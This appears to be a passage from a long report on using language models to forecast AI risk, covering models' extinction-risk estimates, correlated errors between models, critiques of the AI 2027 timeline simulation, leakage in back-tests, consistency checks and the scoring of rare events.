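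None of these tests used forecasts of real events. They also aren't evidence against averaging separate runs, which improved Bridgewater's forecasts of real events. When a model writes five estimates in one answer, it generates the other four after the first, so a bad first estimate can affect them all.

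## What forecasts take over from training data and designers

A language model learns about AI risk from text that people wrote. Other people choose the question, the threshold and often the equations that turn its answers into a forecast. All of this can determine much of the result before any forecasting begins.

### One question, 241 models

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 language models from 33 developers on November 6, 2026, how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. He took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers so that he could compare the models' answers with theirs.

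| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models had no web access. Each model's figure is an average of five runs, which reduces random variation, while each researcher answered only once. Judging by how much the runs differed, single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still about a quarter of the researchers'.

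More expensive models gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (word fragments) to 13.2% at $16. Newer models didn't give higher estimates, but their estimates varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for later ones. Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's best guess, though the maximum setting raised the top of the model's 90% range by 2.7 points compared with medium reasoning.

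Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, which post-training then shapes. In 18% of answers, the model's explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The narrow spread also fits this reading. If 241 people read the same thousand estimates and each reported the average, they would agree closely whether or not those estimates were any good. The models' 10% is neither the median nor the mean of the researchers' answers, so the models' answers probably aren't just copied from that one survey.

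Another possible explanation is that capable models know something about their own abilities. Kauk cites experiments in which models could, to some degree, predict which questions they would answer correctly, describe habits they had picked up in training, and predict their own behaviour in simple tasks better than other models could. If expensive models have more of this knowledge, their higher estimates might be partly based on it.

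The evidence for this is thin. Newer models are generally more capable than older ones at the same price, so self-knowledge should have raised their estimates too, but Kauk found no clear rise. Larger models also memorize more of their training data, which could also explain their higher estimates. And predicting whether you can solve a maths problem is very different from predicting whether systems that other people have yet to build will disempower humanity.

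A developer could distinguish between the two readings by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes published estimates of AI risk, then asking both the same question. Kauk suggests withholding estimates in this way as a future test. So far, researchers have tried the much easier step of withholding human forecasts from the prompt. In the experiment with company earnings, the models forecast more accurately when they hadn't seen the analysts' consensus. But a model may still have learned a number in training that its prompt leaves out, and AIRO's agents, which do their own research, can easily find the experts' medians online.

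### When four models count as one

Averaging cancels errors if forecasters make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same ones. Statisticians express the difference as an effective number of independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters, assumed to be equally accurate, and ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. Four models count as four independent forecasters if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. If the errors of AIRO's four models have a correlation of 0.8, the models count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent forecasters.

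Averaging these four forecasts would reduce the typical random error by only about 8%, whereas averaging four independent forecasts would halve it. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because even a hundred would be equivalent to only about 1.25 independent forecasts.

The 0.8 is an assumption, since nobody can measure errors on AIRO's questions until they resolve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the errors of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 ordinary forecasting questions from Metaculus that had resolved. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent models, although Spiro gives 1.3. Spiro concludes that they are in effect a single oracle with noise, and cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human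 forecasters.

That conclusion is too strong, because a correlation of 0.77 doesn't show that the models reason alike or learned the same mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.84, because both forecasts are usually too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Averaging can't remove this part of the error, so the formula is still a fair guide to how little the Brier score will improve.

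Spiro also tested whether people's errors became more like the models' after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but found that they were more alike before it. On technology questions resolved before the launch, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points on average, and the models overestimated it by almost exactly the same amount. Across five subjects, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.87 before the launch and −0.28 after it. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human errors from their training data. But five subjects is a very small sample, and the human and model errors come largely from the same questions, so an unexpected run of "no" outcomes in one subject would make both sets of forecasts look too high.

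Estimating quantities is a cleaner test because the true value already exists, so chance can't affect it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low counted as equally wrong.

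When the same model answered the same question twice, the errors had a correlation of 0.906, which means that thirty runs of one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs. Averaging thirty runs reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question. Bridgewater similarly found that averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by less than 4%.

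Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so even thirty different models would count as only about 1.65 independent ones. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards about a million. A risk model that uses AI estimates of the number of attackers or dollars of damage could pick up the same distortion. But this pattern explained only about 17% of the error that a model repeated from run to run. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, different models still tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. Shared training text or the way people wrote the questions could explain this. Errors in the answer key seem to have contributed little.

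After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team of models had fallen by 93%, but their shared error had hardly changed. Models that revised their answers alone improved by at least as much as those that debated. The members of a simulated Delphi panel may likewise converge without becoming more accurate.

Most of these models were small, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off their extended reasoning, so the strongest current models may behave differently, but they may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were individually accurate, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. That is discouraging for AIRO, which selects the most capable models and launched with two from each of two companies. But Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between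 models from the same family and models from different families.

Forecasting models built by people have the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models behind the US public health agency's combined COVID-19 forecasts. The combined forecasts achieved a 34% improvement, but in theory the improvement would have been 97% if the models' errors had been independent and unbiased.

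### Mixing model families

The most direct remedy is to combine models that disagree. If two models forecast 40% and 80%, the Brier score of their average forecast is 0.04 lower (better) than the average of their separate scores, whether or not the event happens. The gain is the squared distance of each forecast from their mean, or 0.2². Two models that forecast 58% and 62% gain only 0.0004. Adding a less accurate model can therefore improve the combined forecast more than adding a second copy of the best one.

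Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this on 113 Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025. They used five models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had trained to forecast. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one.

The best team combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the other models' forecasts. The best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where constant guesses of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other could take its place.

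Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score, and they give no confidence intervals. They treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the exact gains. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar but weaker benefit. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of identical models, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model alone.

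So varied model families are worth using, and AIRO could easily add some, but they can't correct an error that every family has learned from the same text.

### Harms the question leaves out

A question also limits what a forecaster can find. Kauk asked each model to choose the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe from four options: loss of control over AI, malicious use, competitive pressure and failures within organisations. At the default settings, 88% of answers named loss of control. The survey couldn't have revealed a fifth cause, even if it were more likely than any of the four.

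The definition of a milestone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues compare two medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but didn't expect full automation of labour until 2116. Automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a very long time for adoption. Even framing the same milestone differently moved the date by 10 to 15 years. A language model that reports "the experts' date for human-level AI" may be reporting either median.

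Thresholds based on deaths miss some serious harms. A government could use AI to watch and silence its opponents for generations without any single event that killed 50 people. The MIT study's definition of catastrophe would count a worldwide collapse of democracy and civil rights, but not a collapse in one country that stayed below the study's thresholds for deaths and financial losses.

Other harms are large only in total. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops benefits worth $2,000 for each of three million people. The loss is $6 billion, far below the $100 billion threshold that LEAP used for its smaller harm event. Twenty such failures in different countries would cost $120 billion, but none would reach the threshold on its own. AIRO's running totals avoid this problem, though only for the kinds of incident they cover.

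Time limits can also exclude a disaster from a forecast. LEAP's catastrophe question covers only disasters that kill more than 10% of people within five years. If AI caused the deaths of 1% of humanity every year for twenty years, about 18% would die, but the disaster wouldn't count because fewer than 5% would die in any five-year period.

Risk models have a similar limit. Jackson and colleagues restricted their workshop report to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some forms of loss of control, leaving out job losses and algorithmic bias. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but a minister who relied only on the resulting models would have no numbers for the harms voters are most likely to notice.

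The methods come from industries where engineers can list most failures beforehand. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a major reactor accident by working through failures of components and safety systems. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings where nobody can write a complete list of failures. Adding up the risks from known paths to harm leaves out the unknown ones, so the total will be too low even if every number in it is right.

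Designers also choose which personas answer. Lorenz and Fritz's cyber panel had no police officer or insurer, although personas mattered far less on that panel than in the AI race game.

One possible remedy is to have outsiders write the questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend involving econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology in forecasting, but do not test this. Fröhling and colleagues' comparison is a partial test, because their simulated participants and human experts found different kinds of risk. In a direct test, nurses, trade unionists and bank supervisors would each write questions about the same AI system. The same models would answer all the questions, and researchers would count the likely harms that only one group asked about.

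### The growth curve in AI 2027

The structure of a calculation can matter as much as the numbers in it. *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the exercise in which Adler played the AI, appeared in April 2025 with a simulation that estimated when a company would build a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of its two methods uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The simulation starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and extends it until it reaches the length required for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, set that length at 10 years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months.

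The designers gave roughly equal weight to two kinds of growth. In one, the horizon doubles at a steady pace. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, shows that infinitely many of these shrinking doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

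The table shows how long each curve takes to rise from 15 minutes, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. It leaves out the simulation's further assumption that AI speeds up AI research, which makes the dates earlier.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
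| Infinite | – | never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference delays the superhuman coder by 28 months with steady doubling, but by only about 8 months with the faster curve. Once the designers agree on the faster curve, their disagreement about how good the AI must be has little effect on the forecast.

The time until infinity is the first doubling time divided by this 10% rate, so it would be 90 months at 5% and 30 months at 15%. The original simulation varied many of its inputs from run to run but kept the 10% fixed.

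A Reddit user whom titotal cites changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

### The designers' reply

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published by the scenario's team in December 2025, argues that an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds should also have a longer doubling time, because doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is. Lowering the starting point should therefore shift the whole curve to a later date. This answers the nanosecond example well, but the forecast date still depends heavily on the 10%.

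They also defended the idea that growth in time horizons will speed up. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than steady doubling allows. They added that long tasks rely on the same general skills of planning and correcting mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less new ability than extending it from one minute to two.

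titotal doubts this, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks. Even if the team is right, its argument doesn't tell us when the speeding up begins. Lifland's own intuition was that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he concluded that the curve was too aggressive at shorter ones. In the simulation, it starts at 15 minutes.

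The data can't determine which curve is right either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. One curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. The team agreed that many different curves fit the past data.

titotal also found a mistake by running the simulation backwards. The designers assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast and, in Lifland's median estimate, would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder. Run back to 2022, the simulation gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI tools had once slowed research down. The team traced this to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code had set the factor at 3.06, when Lifland had intended 1.87.

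Correcting the mistakes titotal identified moved the median date by about nine months. Together with corrections prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small changes by the team, this moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500. Sarma and colleagues want institutions to test influential forecasting models as rigorously as they test climate models, but this correction depended on people like titotal, who did the work in their spare time.

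The second and more complicated method was meant to rely less on the growth curve. It starts from the date when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks. The designers published a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the code didn't use it. Instead, the forecasters entered their own ranges for the date, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had informed these judgements.

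### A new model and an earlier date

The team has since replaced the simulation with one that forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, moved his median arrival date for such an AI from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Part of the reason was a newer version of METR's measurements.

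The new simulation still depends on a required time horizon, which helps determine how much computing power and research progress it will take to build an automated coder. Changing this requirement can move the forecast date without any new evidence about AI. For example, if the time horizon doubles every four months, lowering the requirement from four years to one brings the date forward by eight months.

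Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how long a horizon an automated coder needs. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo thinks the horizon only has to be long enough for the coder to start improving faster than its tasks get longer, an argument Lifland says he doesn't fully understand. Outside the simulation, Lifland attributes the biggest difference between their automated coder forecasts to "a pure vibes-level difference" about how quickly coding agents will improve.

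Comparing the simulation with a model that has a different structure would show how much of the date comes from the simulation's design. In February 2026, a METR researcher published a model of when AI will do nearly all AI research. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the team's new model. Simplifying a model can show which parts are unnecessary, but the two versions still share the assumptions that remain. titotal's pair of curves was a harder test, because they started from the same data and gave completely different forecasts.

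Language models' training data probably includes discussion of *AI 2027*. Almost a million people visited its website in the first weeks, and newspapers, podcasts and forums have discussed its dates ever since. If a recent model also predicts a superhuman coder in the late 2020s, it may have based that date on the evidence, or it may be repeating a date that came from a 10% figure someone wrote into a forecast's code.

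## Checking forecasts against known outcomes and for consistency

If people knew that a language model's forecasts were accurate, it would matter less whether the model had copied a date or worked it out. The quickest way to measure accuracy is to ask the model about events that have already happened. When no outcome is available, researchers can still check whether the model's forecasts contradict one another.

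### Forecasting the past

In a back-test, a researcher picks a past date, gives the model only what people knew on that date, asks about an outcome that is now known, and scores the answer. Bridgewater's question about the bond index was a back-test, since o3 had to answer as if it were still July 21, 2024. The advantage is speed, because a computer can work through a thousand old questions in an afternoon, while a live question about next year's losses from cybercrime takes over a year to score.

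The method fails if information about the outcome reaches the model, a problem researchers call leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen through the model's training data, its search results and even the choice of questions.

### Outcomes the model already knows

The simplest remedy for leakage from training data is to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a chosen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 477 questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 resolved after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. A model that could follow this instruction would score about equally well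 on both sets.

The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. Human forecasters on Metaculus had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones (lower is better), so the older questions weren't much easier.

Comparing two of the models makes the cause clearer. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on later questions, whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data.

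Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to catch its use of facts from after the forecast date. Models trained specifically to reason kept such facts out of 98.8% of their explanations, but they retained a larger advantage on old questions (0.097) than the other models did (0.067). Some violations were obvious. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the application, which happened in 2023.

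The advantage was largest for geopolitics (0.111) and smallest for business (0.010), probably because models memorize heavily reported events best. This makes forecasts of disasters harder to back-test, since wars and pandemics are among the most heavily reported events.

Researchers can instead use only events that happened after the model's training data ended, but the end dates that developers publish are approximate. GPT-4o's published date was October 2023, and its responses denied any knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues gave it a November end date in the prompt, it produced the date and place of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. This may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The model's release date is a firmer limit, but a model released last month can be tested on only a month of events.

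### Old pages with new information

A forecasting system also needs search, and search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these date filters on about 390 resolved questions, with roughly 100 pages for each. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of questions, and a page that gave away the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

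Publishers often update a page without changing its date. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, the search found a database dated 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. It also found a 2016 article with a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023. Some pages give the wrong date.

A page can also reveal an outcome by omitting something. On a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. Questions about catastrophes are especially prone to this, because almost any page from a later year shows that civilisation was still functioning.

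To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages, it scored 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With only pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it, it scored 0.108. The researchers had chosen questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, so the effect in a typical back-test would be smaller. Even so, the difference they measured is much larger than the gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench.

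Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater checked for leaks more carefully than most teams. They had a language model flag suspicious search results, checked 502 of its decisions by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% of results leaked the answer. Removing every flagged result changed the system's score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flagged results changed it to 0.1166. But the hand check also found nine leaks among 421 results the model had not flagged, or 2.1%, so the true rate is probably above 1.65%. The replacement test also does not cover questions with fewer than five flagged results, although one page can be enough to reveal an answer.

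The effect of leakage also depends on the model. With gpt-oss-120b in place of o3, the system scored 0.1076 on the prediction-market questions, better than with any other model the team tried. The team discarded this result after finding that 17% of the system's search queries had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. The live test in August 2025, on markets that were still open, is therefore better evidence of the system's skill than any of its back-tests.

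Stricter filters help but don't solve the problem. *OracleProto* (2026), which describes a framework for back-testing, reports an audit that found leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter. If leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 50 such results per question would see at least one leak on about half the questions. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's written reasons into separate claims, checking when each became public, and making the model answer again using only the claims that pass this check. This should catch leaks that appear in the reasons, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that remembered outcomes can affect a forecast without appearing there.

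El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web from before the cutoff. Even then, a modern search engine may rank old pages using newer knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

### Questions written with hindsight

A back-test can reveal the answer to a question if it includes only questions that have already resolved. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040. If she can already mark your answer, you can safely say yes, because the question could only have resolved by 2035 if people had found alien life. Similarly, in 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a back-test run in 2025 could include that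 question only if she had already died, and the answer had to be no.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another gave away the answer in this way. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Questions generated from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers rarely mention things that didn't happen. One data set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues judged over 90% of the questions in that data set to be overly specific in this way. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

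A back-test built from a database of AI incidents would have this problem too. The database would supply many real accidents, but researchers would have to invent the examples that didn't happen. A model could then score well by learning to recognise the invented examples, which wouldn't help it predict future accidents.

### Waiting for the answer

Registering forecasts before the outcome occurs prevents all of these leaks. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests work this way. For the record to be useful, forecasters need to publish the exact question, the rule for settling it, the model version and every forecast. Otherwise, a company could register a hundred versions of its system and later advertise only the best one.

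AIRO's forecasts for 2030 will take more than four years to resolve, and by then its current models will be long out of date. The results would provide some evidence about the method, but little about the models people are using in 2031.

Registration also doesn't remove luck, especially when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and every event on a list has a 90% chance of happening if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster answers 50% to everything and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes the first party will win and answers 90% to everything. She can expect a score of 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses, an average of 0.41. She is the worse forecaster, but half the time she scores far better than the honest one, and in a contest with many entrants someone like her will probably win.

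The speed of AI progress could have the same effect as the election. A model that always assumes rapid progress will do well on hundreds of AI questions in a fast year, and its record will look much more impressive than it should because those answers depend on a single correct guess.

### Checks that need no outcome

A forecast for 2050 can't be scored today, but it may already contradict another forecast. A catastrophe by 2030 would also be a catastrophe by 2050, so the first can't be more likely than the second. The chances that an event will and won't happen must also add up to 100%, which OptimismBench tests with paired questions.

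A model's conditional forecasts must also be consistent with its other forecasts. If a model gives a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe if that happens, it should give a 4% chance that both will happen.

A forecaster who had to bet on contradictory forecasts would lose money. Suppose she gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that party wins. Someone can sell her both tickets for $1.20 and pay out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how serious a contradiction is. The formula gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Giving an event and its opposite probabilities of 89% and 1% counts as more than five times as bad as giving them 50% and 60%, although both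 totals are ten points away from 100%. This makes the measure better suited to rare disasters than one based only on the total.

They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the contradictions in each forecaster's predictions with its Brier score on resolved questions. The table gives the correlations for some of the checks. A high positive correlation means that forecasters with more contradictory predictions also tended to be less accurate.

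| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B if A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Chance of "A and B" fits the chances of A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
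| Chance of "A or B" fits the chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first two checks, which both multiply conditional probabilities, did best on both sets of questions. The two simplest checks, on opposites and on events that imply others, did much worse on the questions made from news. An AI risk dashboard could easily pass the check on dates (2030 against 2050), and passing would be only weak evidence of its accuracy.

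Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the combined consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues also compared few forecasters, and they warn that later models may not follow the same pattern. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which should allow a better test.

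Wording can also create apparent contradictions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tested a model called Jev, compared two ways of phrasing the opposite of a statement. Jev's probabilities for the two phrasings differed by 6 percentage points on average, about as much as its probabilities for a statement and its opposite missed adding up to 100%. Researchers should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a model's probabilities conflict.

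### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself on opposites or rewordings, but it has no skill. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' and the experts' median forecasts of extinction also passed a consistency check, since both rose with later dates, but they differed by a factor of 200 for 2030. At least one group must have been badly wrong about the risk, and the check on dates doesn't show which.

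Removing contradictions can reduce the total error of a set of forecasts whatever happens, an argument that *Probability Contracts* (2026) traces to work by Predd and colleagues in 2009. Suppose a forecaster gives an event and its opposite 60% each. Whether or not the event happens, the squared errors are 0.16 for one forecast and 0.36 for the other, a total of 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% reduces the total to 0.50. But if the event happens, the error for the event itself rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and only the forecast for its opposite improves, so someone who cares mainly about the original question may gain nothing.

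In Paleka and colleagues' experiments, adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one check reduced contradictions of that kind, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or the results of other checks. A newer Bridgewater and MIT study, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.1 on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each question, the researchers generated related ones, such as its opposite, and had GPT-5.1 forecast them all separately. Its squared error on opposites was 0.047, which means that the probabilities it gave a question and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

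They then compared several ways of revising the forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Contradictions left |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest set of consistent numbers | −2.8% | none |
| Language model asked to reconcile them | +4.0% | none |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | about half |
| Model trained to reconcile them | −9.3% | 10% to 20% |

Negative changes are improvements. The first two methods removed every contradiction, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them worse. For the best method, the researchers trained a smaller model on past outcomes and gave it GPT-5.1's reasons for each forecast. Without the reasons, the improvement fell to 2.7%. A contradiction shows that at least one number is wrong, and the reasons can help identify which.

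The fairest comparison for the 9.3% is the 6.6% from averaging ten runs, because both methods need many extra forecasts. Yuan and colleagues also found that Platt scaling, the kind of correction for caution that had improved o3's forecasts, made GPT-5.1's forecasts about 1.7% worse. This supports Cassi AI's view that newer models don't need it.

### Why small probabilities are hard to score

A forecast of 0.1% and one of 1% have very different implications for policy, but it takes a lot of evidence to tell which is right. The log score is better suited to this than the Brier score. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

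log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Log scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. Like the Brier score, the log score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity.

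Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. If the event happens, the first does better by ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303. If it doesn't, the second does better by ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905. On average, the first forecaster gains

0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.014 per question.

If someone initially considers two forecasters equally likely to be right, the difference between their total log scores is the natural logarithm of the odds she should give in favor of the higher scorer after seeing the outcomes. Odds of 20 to 1 require a difference of ln 20, or about 3.0. At an average difference of 0.014 per question, that takes about 210 independent questions.

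The average hides a lot of luck, because nearly all the evidence comes from the few events that happen. After 210 questions, the possibilities are:

| Events that happened | Chance | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6.7 to 1 for the 0.1% forecaster |
| One | 26% | 1.5 to 1 for the 1% forecaster |
| Two | 27% | 15 to 1 for the 1% forecaster |
| Three or more | 35% | over 150 to 1 for the 1% forecaster |

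The chance of reaching 20 to 1 is therefore only 35%, and the chance that the evidence points to the wrong forecaster is 12%. An 80% chance of reaching 20 to 1 would take about 430 questions. The questions must also be independent, so rewording a question about the same AI accident wouldn't help.

On the Brier score, the better forecaster of rare events has an expected gain of (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 per question. If one forecaster gives an ordinary event a 65% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, the first gains 0.0375 over the second. That equals the expected gain from about 460 rare-event questions. On the log score, the same five-point difference equals the expected gain from only about six.

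But the log score is very sensitive to mistakes in recording outcomes. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when researchers used an AI search tool to settle questions. If the true chance of an event is 0.1% and 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, it will be recorded as happening about 1.1% of the time. The forecaster who said 1% will then appear right, even though her forecast was ten times too high. For rare events, people should check every recorded "yes" by hand.

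A less useful forecaster can do better on a calibration test. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Her forecasts are more useful and get better Brier and log scores, but she looks badly calibrated because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true.

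### A protocol for testing a forecaster

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a language model can forecast AI incidents in 2028. Before 2028 begins, the institute should register the questions, the rules for settling them, the model's version and instructions, and every forecast, with and without any statistical correction.

The institute should then score each topic separately, and score rare events separately from common ones. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events but no skill on the toss-ups scores about 0.125 overall. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events but some skill on the toss-ups scores about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. An institute concerned with disasters would choose the wrong forecaster if it looked only at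 the combined score.

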